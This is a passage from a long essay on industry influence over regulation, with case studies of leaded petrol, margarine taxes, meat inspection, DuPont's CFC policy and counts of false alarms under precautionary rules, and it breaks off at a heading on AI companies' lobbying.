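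Hamilton said that lead was a slow, cumulative poison and that she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe. She argued that a factory could enforce precautions but a whole country would not keep them up, and she asked the chemists to find something else. In 1916, a coating for British fighter planes was poisoning the workers who applied it. Chemists found a substitute during the war, after about 92 workers had fallen ill and 12 had died.

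Frank Howard of Standard Oil answered that the companies could not give up a "gift from heaven" because of a possible hazard. His argument was much stronger if there was no alternative. Midgley had told the American Chemical Society in April that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would prevent knock. Kettering was more careful at the conference, conceding that alcohols and aromatic compounds, a group that includes benzene, allowed high compression without knock, but he said that most ordinary petrol did not.

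The companies' own papers contradict Midgley. In a 1922 engineering paper he had described alcohol and benzene as known remedies for knock, and in a memo he called alcohol "the fuel of the future". In September 1925 Howard wrote to Kettering that blends with benzol, as the trade called benzene, were "equal or superior" to Ethyl at preventing knock. Standard's own benzol blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington, where some of the people at the conference could have bought it, that the company could not replace it.

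The New York World reported that the organisers had planned to hear from inventors who claimed to have safer additives, but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope. They had expected the conference to last four or five days, but it finished in one.

### A verdict with no deadline

The conference asked Cumming to appoint an expert committee, which reviewed a study of men exposed to leaded petrol at garages and filling stations in Dayton and Cincinnati. Some had damaged red blood cells, but none showed obvious signs of lead poisoning.

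The committee relied on a test from Ethyl's laboratory to estimate how much lead the public would breathe. The company had found little lead in the exhaust and concluded that 70% of the lead must have stayed in the engine. Half of the remainder turned up in the engine oil, which left about 15% for the air. That share can't have stayed so low for long, because deposits in an engine eventually stop growing, and most of the lead that goes in must then come out. Independent researchers who measured city air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had expected.

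In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. But it warned that it had studied few people for a short time, that wider use might create a hazard it hadn't seen, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease. It said the investigation must not lapse and asked for public money to continue it. The *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, which the states were to adopt, also allowed for changes as knowledge grew.

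Kovarik thinks that some members leaned towards the industry and that the committee was under pressure to finish within months. But a company would hardly have written those warnings. A provisional verdict was defensible in 1926 if someone followed it up. However, Ethyl could keep selling without having to prove anything by a deadline, and its owners were the only people willing to pay for decades of research.

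### How Kehoe's research worked

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati, began examining workers at GM's Dayton plant in June 1924. The list of delegates to the Washington conference gave only his medical college as his affiliation, though he told the delegates about his work at the plant. A list of documents filed with *Progress Report No. VI* (1925) of the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning shows that he also prepared Ethyl's letter to the conference about the hazards. He became Ethyl's medical director and the head of a university laboratory named after Kettering, while remaining a professor.

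Kehoe defended leaded petrol by claiming that people naturally absorb lead, that the body has ways of coping with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, some for years, and compared what they took in with what they excreted.

From this work Kehoe set the threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. These were the levels at which a doctor could expect to notice symptoms, so they would not reveal whether lead had made a child slower at school without making the child visibly ill. In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms per decilitre, about a quarter of Kehoe's limit for children but well above 10, the level that later worried health officials.

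His belief that lead was natural depended on whom he treated as normal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary townspeople have 20 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood and garage workers have 25. A scientist who takes the townspeople as the baseline will report that garage work adds a little to the natural level. But if people had only 0.2 before industry began to spread lead, the townspeople are at 100 times the natural level and the workers at 125 times. Testing more townspeople won't reveal the mistake, because industry has exposed them all. Lead in a laboratory's air and water could also contaminate the samples, which made the supposed natural level look even higher.

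Kehoe estimated that people took in about a third of a milligram of lead a day from food and drink, and as little as one-twentieth of that from breathing. Some of the lead they swallowed could also have come from cars, because lead from exhaust settles on soil and crops and in household dust. The low figure for breathing therefore made exhaust seem less important than it may have been.

Ethyl's founders had accepted this theory before Kehoe spent decades testing it. Howard recalled in 1960 that Midgley had argued "from the outset" that lead was everywhere and that only the balance of intake and output mattered. Kehoe may have sincerely agreed. A company can support people who already share its view without changing anyone's mind, as the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about AI research.

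Scientists whose findings were less favourable to the industry had more trouble. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had suffered lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered to support his research and, when he refused, threatened to sue him.

### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), became involved by accident while trying to work out the age of the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of the two in a meteorite show its age. But lead from the air, the water, his clothes and even his hair kept getting into his samples. He developed strict methods to keep it out, then discovered that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead.

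In 1965 Patterson published his estimate that the northern hemisphere's atmosphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He wrote that people were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" and that no evidence supported Kehoe's idea of a harmless threshold. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but favoured publication so that others could demolish the argument. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966, where Kehoe said that his results were definitive and that nobody needed to consider alternatives to lead.

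Patterson lost research funding, and oil-industry members of a Caltech board pressed his dean to dismiss him. He kept his job, and other funders paid for studies of polar ice and seabed sediment that confirmed his findings. His willingness to lose funding is good evidence that he was sincere, but the ice is better evidence that he was right, because other scientists could measure it too.

Patterson's measurements showed that modern lead levels were unnatural, but not that they were harmful. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created in 1970, thought he was probably right but left his work out of their main case for regulation. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, explain that his findings were hard to connect to particular amounts of lead in petrol. Officials also feared that the companies,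 which had attacked Patterson for years, might discredit him in court and bring the rule down, so the attacks had some effect even though he was right.

In the 1970s, the child psychiatrist Herbert Needleman supplied better evidence of harm. Teeth preserve a record of past exposure that blood doesn't, so he and his colleagues collected them from 2,500 schoolchildren. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social background. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but the EPA's advisers dismissed the accusation. A federal research agency investigated him in 1991 at the suggestion of a law firm representing Ethyl, and he was vindicated again.

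### Why the carmakers changed sides

GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl to a small Virginia paper company in 1962. By then GM had been working for at least four years on the catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gases by passing them over platinum, which lead ruins. GM may have sold because it foresaw this conflict, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in three pollutants from car exhaust, and GM decided that catalytic converters were the best way to achieve it. Lead damages these converters, so GM, which had brought leaded petrol to market, now needed unleaded petrol. The EPA wrote a rule that made unleaded petrol available for new cars with converters.

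The change in GM's commercial interest was not evidence about lead's effect on health, because lead was just as poisonous when GM owned half of Ethyl. An oil refiner could fairly have complained that GM wanted other companies to pay for a cleaner fuel that would help GM sell cars, but that complaint would have been irrelevant to whether exhaust was harming children.

### Two junior officials and the EPA rule

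Unleaded fuel for new cars alone would have left older cars emitting lead for years, so in February 1972 the EPA proposed limits on leaded petrol to protect health. Carmakers had much less to gain from this second rule. The agency gave most of the work to David Hanson, who was in his first full-time job, and Kenneth Bridbord, a young doctor, because nobody else was free.

The additive makers argued that catalytic converters would eventually end the use of lead in petrol anyway, that lead in the air contributed almost nothing to people's exposure, and that the chemicals replacing lead might cause cancer. An industry delegation told the head of the EPA that people needed lead to grow properly. A lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job. In a lawsuit brought by the largest additive maker, lawyers questioned Bridbord under oath for two days.

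Some opponents had no ties to the industry. Many public health scientists worried that a campaign against leaded petrol would take attention and money from old houses, where flaking lead paint was poisoning children. The companies cultivated these scientists' support, and in 1974 Ethyl employees published an article attributing nearly all the lead in the soil around houses to paint. The federal health department also opposed the rule, partly because it resented sharing its responsibilities with a new agency. People who study present harms from AI similarly fear that talk of future harms will take attention and money from their work, though in the case of lead both hazards were real.

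The EPA based its first proposal on an equation linking lead in the air to lead in blood, but both independent scientists and the industry found weaknesses in it. The agency sent seven questions to researchers around the country and rebuilt its case around dust. Lead from exhaust settled near busy roads, and children swallowed it when they put dirty hands in their mouths. By focusing on dust, the agency also answered Kehoe's argument that people swallowed more lead than they breathed.

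In October 1973 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, persuaded a federal court to give the EPA 30 days to decide. An Arab oil embargo had produced long queues at filling stations, and senior officials told Bridbord and Hanson that removing lead was politically impossible. The agency issued the rule on 6 December. It required refiners to cut the lead in the average gallon in stages, from 2.2 grams to 0.5 grams by 1979.

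Ethyl and DuPont sued, and a three-judge panel set the rule aside in January 1975. The full court restored it in March 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. For fifty years the companies had kept selling leaded petrol because nobody could prove how much damage it did. The ruling let the EPA restrict it on evidence of danger, without waiting for that proof.

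### Fifty refineries and one

Industry witnesses had warned that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson report that only one closure, of a small, old refinery, was attributed to the rule. They helped write it and have reason to judge it favourably, but they would be unlikely to overlook dozens of closures. The slow timetable probably helped refineries stay open by giving them years to change their equipment.

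In 1985 the EPA cut the lead limit from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1 grams, effective January 1986. It estimated that the change would cost about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion, in 1983 dollars. Roughly three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, for which the evidence was newest and least certain. The other benefits still came to about $1.9 billion. Savings on car maintenance alone exceeded the cost, because leaded fuel corroded engines and exhaust systems.

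The average blood lead level in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The share of children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from nearly 80% in the late 1970s to under 5% by the early 1990s, according to Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Limits on lead in paint and plumbing also helped, but blood lead followed lead in petrol closely from year to year.

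Angrand and colleagues added 38 reports from around the world to an earlier review of 17 studies and again found that blood lead fell as petrol lead fell in most places. In Mumbai, blood lead stayed about the same while the lead in each gallon halved, but drivers were buying twice as much petrol. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell for several years before petrol lead did. The review didn't grade the quality of the studies, so it is stronger evidence that the pattern was widespread than that any particular share of the fall in blood lead was due to petrol.

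The cleaner air also made low-level harm easier to detect. Bridbord and Hanson point out that when virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, researchers had no group of children with lower levels to compare them with.

### Sales abroad

As rich countries stopped using leaded petrol, the makers of the lead additive sold more of it elsewhere. In 1996 the World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out and estimated that the savings on health care would be more than ten times the cost. Yet Kitman wrote that in 2000 the British company Octel and its partner Ethyl expected the business to end eventually and planned to keep selling to poorer countries until then. Venezuela's state oil company sold only leaded petrol until 1999, and a study there found that 63% of newborns had blood lead levels above those considered safe under US guidelines.

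Octel later changed its name to Innospec. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales of the additive. It had also paid Iraqi officials to make sure a competitor's additive failed a field test. British courts later convicted four of its former executives.

Algeria became the last country to stop using leaded petrol in road vehicles, in 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn it.

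### Were the alternatives practical?

Historians agree about most of the health damage but not about whether America could have managed without leaded petrol in 1925. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who documented much of the damage, wrote in 1989 that tetraethyl lead had allowed the car to develop "essentially as we know it today". A 1986 toxicology textbook claimed that nobody had yet found a cost-effective alternative.

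Kovarik challenged this view in *The Ethyl Controversy* (1993), after reading Midgley's papers, which a GM archive had released the year before. He made the case to engineers in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994). Some of his evidence is speculative. For instance, an Ethyl chemist's chart compared 11 additives and left room for a twelfth, and he suspects that someone had removed alcohol. At a conference in 2007, another scholar objected that producing alcohol takes more energy than it yields. Kovarik accepts that reasonable people differ on this question.

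Still, the memos leave little doubt that Ethyl's owners knew of alternatives that worked. In the 1930s Standard Oil part-owned a British brand of petrol with 30% alcohol, while oil companies in America disparaged such fuels before Congress.

The quantity of alcohol needed is a better objection. Kettering expected Americans to use 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925. Blending all of it with 10% to 20% alcohol would have taken 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol a year, during Prohibition. But alcohol didn't have to replace lead everywhere. Some refiners could have used benzol, and others could have invested in better refining, which was already producing petrol that knocked less. Lead production had also started small, at a plant in Dayton that made 160 gallons a day.

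The alternatives also had hazards. Benzol contains benzene, which causes cancer, so a ban that led every refiner to switch to benzol could have replaced one poison with another. The claim that lead was the only material available was false, but perhaps no single replacement was as cheap, plentiful and safe as everyone would have liked.

### What the five questions would have found in 1925

Many businesses would have gained from a ban on leaded petrol. Distillers and benzol producers would have sold more fuel, and Sun Oil was already marketing a competing blend. Ford, a major rival of GM, wrote to a member of the federal committee recommending alcohol. GM could have called the ban a scheme to help its competitors, and they would have gained from it, but leaded petrol was still dangerous. Those competitors also stood to gain far less from a ban than GM, Standard Oil and DuPont did from its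 failure.

If we exclude sources with a stake in leaded petrol, including the Bureau of Mines report and Ethyl's exhaust test, the only evidence of safety is a few short surveys of workers and the Navy's experience. That still leaves the workers' deaths and the evidence that lead was poisonous and built up in the body, but nobody had good independent measurements of lead in the streets. One scientist at the conference said, accurately, that there was a hazard but that nobody yet knew how great it was.

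The companies' spending was better evidence of what they believed than their statements to the conference. GM had sought control over when and how the Bureau of Mines published its findings, which it would have had less reason to do if it had been confident of the result. Henderson had given up research money to stay independent. Ethyl gave up revenue when it suspended sales, but bans were in force and newspapers were covering the deaths heavily, so the suspension is weak evidence of what its owners believed.

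The 1926 settlement let sales grow without limit, while the warnings depended on money nobody had promised. A neutral drafter would probably not have written it that way. She might have allowed limited sales for a few years, made Ethyl pay for street measurements by scientists it didn't choose, and required a fresh decision at the end. The five questions don't show that an immediate ban was right. In 1925 nobody could have known what small amounts of lead did to children's minds, because instruments that could measure such small amounts didn't exist until the 1940s.

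The evidence of capture is strong but incomplete under the stricter standard that Carpenter and Moss set. The companies deliberately influenced what officials knew, and the Public Health Service relied on them for data for about forty years. But until 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from this kind of pollution, so some of the delay would probably have happened even without Ethyl.

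## When restriction served producers, and how often alarms were false

American butter producers sought and won restrictions on margarine, which was mostly harmless. A generation later, the makers of leaded petrol fought restrictions on their product, which was harming people.

### The tax on yellow margarine

Margarine reached American shops in the 1870s as a cheap substitute for butter, made largely from beef fat. Dairy organisations lobbied against it across the country, and Minnesota banned its production and sale in 1885, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota’s Margarine Battles, 1885–1975*. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and imposed annual licence fees. A blog post, *the war on margarine* (2023), gives the fees as $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers.

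The licence could matter more than the tax. It would have worked out to ten cents a pound for a grocer who sold 480 pounds a year, but one cent a pound for a grocer who sold 4,800, so many small shops had little reason to stock margarine.

Supporters of the law told Congress that margarine came from diseased animals and ruined digestion. Several chemists, including Charles Chandler of Columbia, testified that it was wholesome. There was better evidence of fraud, since some shopkeepers did sell margarine as butter. According to ATF, the US agency that regulates alcohol, tobacco and firearms, the dairy industry appealed to Congress both because it feared that customers would be deceived and because it wanted to protect its market share.

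The wording of the law helps to separate these motives. To stop fraud, Congress needed labels and someone to enforce them, and the act provided both. It had the tax authorities appoint "an analytical chemist and a microscopist" and set a $50 fine for traders who knowingly bought unstamped margarine for resale, according to the National Archives' *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Oleomargarine* (2015). But the act also taxed honestly labeled margarine, which only makes sense if the aim was to reduce sales.

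In 1902 Congress raised the tax on coloured margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent. Defenders of the change argued that yellow dye helped margarine pass for butter. But dairies dyed their own pale winter butter, and the 1886 act's definition of butter explicitly allowed colouring. A neutral legislator worried about dye would have treated both products alike.

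The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1904. Manufacturers avoided it by selling white margarine with a capsule of yellow dye for customers to mix in at home. By 1910 they were making more than 140 million pounds a year, 25 million more than in 1902, according to Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink*. Some states had gone further and required margarine to be pink.

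*If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999) attributes the American margarine laws, and the stricter Canadian ones, to the power of interest groups. AIER, a free-market institute, describes the same imbalance between organised producers and scattered consumers that Stigler saw in the oil quotas. The repeal in 1950 also supports this explanation, as no new health finding prompted it. Margarine had become a common food during the war, and by then manufacturers were making it mostly from cottonseed and soybean oil, and many American farmers therefore wanted more of it sold.

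Margarine did later turn out to have a health problem. Manufacturers began hardening vegetable oil with hydrogen, which can create trans fats, and in the 1990s researchers linked these fats to heart disease. This doesn't vindicate the dairy lobby of 1886, because nobody made margarine that way yet, but it does show that a judgment that a product is harmless applies only to the product as it is made at the time.

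### Meat inspection, and who paid for it

The large Chicago meat packers' factories were a real hazard. After Upton Sinclair described them in his novel *The Jungle* in 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt, who distrusted Sinclair, sent two investigators, Charles Neill and James Reynolds. They reported that workers shovelled meat from dirty wooden floors and pushed it about in rotting carts. Nobody knew how many people the meat made ill, but neither investigator competed with the packers, and their evidence did not depend on anyone who did.

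The packers told Congress that they favoured more federal inspection. American sales were suffering and foreign buyers were wary, so a government stamp was valuable to the packers, but they objected to paying for it. Senator Albert Beveridge's bill would have charged them a fee for each animal and made them print dates on canned meat. The packers and their allies in the House removed both provisions, and the final law provided $3 million a year of public money for inspection.

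Historians disagree about how much the packers wanted the law. The older account is that public outrage forced it on them. In 1963 the left-wing historian Gabriel Kolko argued that they had welcomed it because it would reassure customers and burden small competitors. The economist Patrick Newman agrees that the law drove small firms out of business, but he thinks the packers were mainly defending themselves. Other interest groups kept proposing harsh bills, and the packers lobbied to turn these to their advantage. If he is right, a company can gain from a rule it never asked for.

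Newman is a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, so he and Kolko reached similar conclusions from opposite politics. The 1906 act did not apply to every small firm, however. It covered only meat that crossed state or national borders, so a slaughterhouse that sold all its meat locally was exempt. Compliance costs would have been hardest on medium-sized firms trying to ship meat to other states, and those firms were also the most likely to grow into serious competitors.

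Gary Libecap's research often comes up in this dispute, but it concerns an earlier law, the inspection act of 1891. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (1991) traces that act partly to local slaughterhouses that were losing customers to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and to farmers who had to sell their cattle to the big packers. On his account, the law began as an attack on the dominant firms. Libecap found "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at the time (quoted in Mises Wiki, *Meat packing*). His finding gives reason to doubt the alarm of 1891, but it doesn't refute what Neill and Reynolds saw fifteen years later.

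Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act on the same day as the 1906 meat act. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, attribute it to a mixture of causes. Some producers wanted to handicap their competitors, reformers wanted consumers to know what they were buying, and journalists and officials had their own reasons to stir up concern. A similar mixture fits the meat act better than any single motive does.

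The packers' influence looks like weak capture at most by Moss and Carpenter's standard. They deliberately changed the bill in their favour, but the public still got inspection it had reason to want. If legislators had rejected the whole law because the packers liked it, conditions on the packing-plant floors would have stayed the same.

### How DuPont changed its mind about CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced toxic gases in refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting up to the stratosphere and releasing chlorine there. Chlorine breaks down ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

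DuPont had over half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, to which it and other companies contributed $3 million to $5 million. It also warned that businesses connected to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. This resembles the tobacco companies' method, except that DuPont said publicly it would stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, so its critics could later hold it to that.

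Consumers reacted before Congress did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and federal agencies then proposed phasing out most aerosol uses. American CFC makers now had too many factories, and for more than a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept their aerosol customers.

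The science then became less alarming for a while. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by a campaign group, quotes the company as saying in 1979 that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected". The statement served DuPont's interests, but it was correct as far as anyone then knew. DuPont helped organise an industry lobby against further regulation in 1980 and stopped funding its research on substitutes, which nobody would buy while cheaper CFCs were legal.

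In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. They couldn't yet say whether CFCs were responsible. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause serious ozone loss under almost every assumption they tried. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits.

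DuPont also had a commercial reason to do so. CFCs had become a poor business, and the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. If customers bought only a third of the volume at five times the price, revenue would still rise by two-thirds. Few companies could make such complicated chemicals, so there would be less competition. Buyers wouldn't resist much either, because the gas was a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator. But all of this required governments to take the cheaper product off the market.

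The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. Soon afterwards research aircraft over Antarctica found strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. DuPont still resisted faster cuts, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators on 4 March 1988 that the evidence didn't yet point to a need for dramatic reductions. Later that month an international panel, whose only member from industry was DuPont's McFarland, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

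A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of that decision. But Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company's officials knew the panel's findings would soon bring faster regulation. They also think the decision was already clear to management, because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. In *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, Smith (1998) rules out the explanation that new managers had brought new values, because the same people had been in charge through the earlier changes of strategy.

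CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, but DuPont waited until 1986 to support limits on them, so profit doesn't explain the timing. Nor does science explain why the company then wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, when the EPA wanted ten.

DuPont's European competitors suspected that it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. They were partly right about the motive, but the ozone really was disappearing. DuPont's denials in the 1970s and its endorsement in 1986 were both weak evidence about ozone loss, because each suited its business at the time. The aircraft measurements were strong evidence regardless of who sold the substitutes.

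The treaty favoured large producers over small ones, especially in developing countries. When governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, they set up a fund to help poorer countries but refused to make companies license their new technology. A neutral drafter might have required licensing at a reasonable price, which would have protected the ozone layer just as well and let in more competitors. But DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, and electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning with water instead of buying DuPont's new chemicals.

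The restriction worked. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Four false alarms out of 88

Anyone can choose cases to suit an argument, so a count would be more useful. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume about hazards that governments had ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable. The agency tried to supply such examples in a second volume, in 2013, with a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, based on a 2007 paper they wrote with Martin Krayer von Krauss.

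For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist. They sorted the cases as follows.

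| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy created or threatened another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
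| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. The US government approved irradiated bacon in 1963 but withdrew the approval in 1968 after animal studies raised doubts. It then approved no new uses for many years, although later reviews found irradiated food safe. In 1976 the government began to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It had vaccinated 40 million people when it stopped because of reports of a rare nerve disease among them. In 1971 it had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the blight to destroy much of the harvest.

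Only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a technology. The response to swine flu was a vaccination campaign and the response to the blight was a planting programme, so those two cases provide little evidence about how often governments wrongly restrict products.

Hansen and Tickner started from accusations of false alarm, not from a list of all precautionary rules, so their figure of four in 88, or about 5%, is also not the share of such rules that were mistaken. Most of the cases came from a few authors. According to the table at the end of Hansen and Tickner's chapter, 28 of the 88 rest at least partly on the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The council has taken money from chemical and food companies.

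The share of false alarms depends heavily on how we count the 32 unsettled cases. If we compare only the 28 real risks with the four false alarms, one in eight was false. If all the unsettled cases had led to regulation and then proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. Hansen and Tickner can reasonably leave a case unsettled when the evidence is inconclusive, but their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" needs stronger evidence.

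Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and Tickner were also too quick to call risks real. He says they treated disputed statistical links as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. He argues that an imaginary risk could be classified as real under these criteria, which may be why so few false alarms appeared. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by the overall result.

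The review is better evidence about accusations of false alarm. Critics had listed ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke as needless scares. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries spread such accusations deliberately, though they can't tell from their count how often this happened.

The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s, and decades later judged whether the warnings had been right. He found 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. That makes 42% of the warnings false, far more than the 5% people remember from the other study. The figures don't conflict, because Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government had acted on them.

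Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished the valid warnings at the time. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be right than others. These are rough guides because there were only 31 cases. The reviewer also points out that Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT, was writing as a journalist and citizen.

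Neither study recorded who stood to profit, so we can't tell from them whether alarms are more often false when powerful producers support them. A count that did record this would have to include cases that are hard to classify, such as cyclamates, which are cheap artificial sweeteners. The American sugar industry paid for research into their dangers in the 1960s, and the government banned them in 1969. Hansen and Tickner list the evidence as still unsettled.

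### Products that nobody made

More fundamentally, a list of false alarms omits ideas that companies drop because approval would cost too much. A restricted product appears on the list only if scientists have studied it and found it safe. Nobody does those studies for a dropped idea, and patients who might have benefited never learn what they missed. In a related objection to the strongest form of the precautionary principle, Sunstein (2003) argues that every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids all risky choices forbids everything.

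Drug approval offers a way to estimate the loss. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required American drug companies to prove that new medicines worked. Companies already had to show that medicines were safe, and the official Frances Kelsey had used that older rule to keep thalidomide off the American market. The new requirement therefore addressed a different problem from the one that had frightened the public.

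American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman used earlier market trends to estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, and concluded that it had caused most of the drop. He judged the net loss to patients comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on all their prescriptions.

Officials replied that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed and that most of the missing drugs were minor. Three economists, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins, disputed Peltzman's method of using a drug's sales to infer how much patients gained from it. When the government reviewed 3,443 products it had approved before 1962, it also found 1,051 ineffective. A law that kept such drugs off the market would have saved patients money and sometimes protected their health.

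Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. They found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in America during the 1960s, but only about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law was evidently making discovery harder in both countries, though the law probably made it worse. The loss of new drugs due to the law was real, but smaller than the fall from 40 to 16 suggests.

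Thomas later found that the law had hurt small American drug companies much more than large ones. The large companies' research suffered a little, but weaker competition helped them more than this hurt them. Many drug companies had fought the bill, so here too some firms profited from a rule they hadn't wanted.

Nuclear power is harder to judge. Critics of precaution blame public fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island for ending the construction of new American reactors and leaving the country dependent on coal and gas. Hansen and Tickner answer that the industry was already in trouble. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. They also cite the cost of nuclear electricity and its waste as reasons for caution.

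High cost is a weak reason to justify a restriction, since a company can decide for itself not to build something unprofitable. Safety rules can also raise that cost, for instance by delaying construction while the owner pays interest. More importantly, Hansen and Tickner mostly ask whether reactors were dangerous, not whether they were more dangerous than what replaced them.

Germany's response to the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, allows that comparison. Germany shut several reactors immediately and the rest over the following years. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that power stations burning fossil fuels, mainly coal, replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They calculated that this harm far exceeded the benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents. The estimate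 depends on a model of how the power stations would otherwise have run, but it makes the right comparison. The owners of coal-fired stations also gained from the closures, although fear of an accident is enough to explain the policy.

The kind of rule determines who bears the burden of official delay. Hansen and Tickner think agencies tend to ignore hazards, because admitting one obliges them to act and invites a fight with industry. Critics of drug approval think agencies are too cautious, because the public blames officials for a drug that kills people but seldom for one that arrives late. Both can be right, because official inaction leaves a product on the market if it is already on sale but keeps it off if it needs approval first.

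Hansen and Tickner suggest that mistaken restrictions may do only short-lived harm, because governments can quickly notice and correct them. The swine flu programme fits this view, since it ended within a year. But the federal margarine tax lasted 64 years, although nobody needed new science to see what was wrong with it. Dairy farmers profited from the tax and so had a strong reason to keep it.

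## What AI companies have lobbied and paid for

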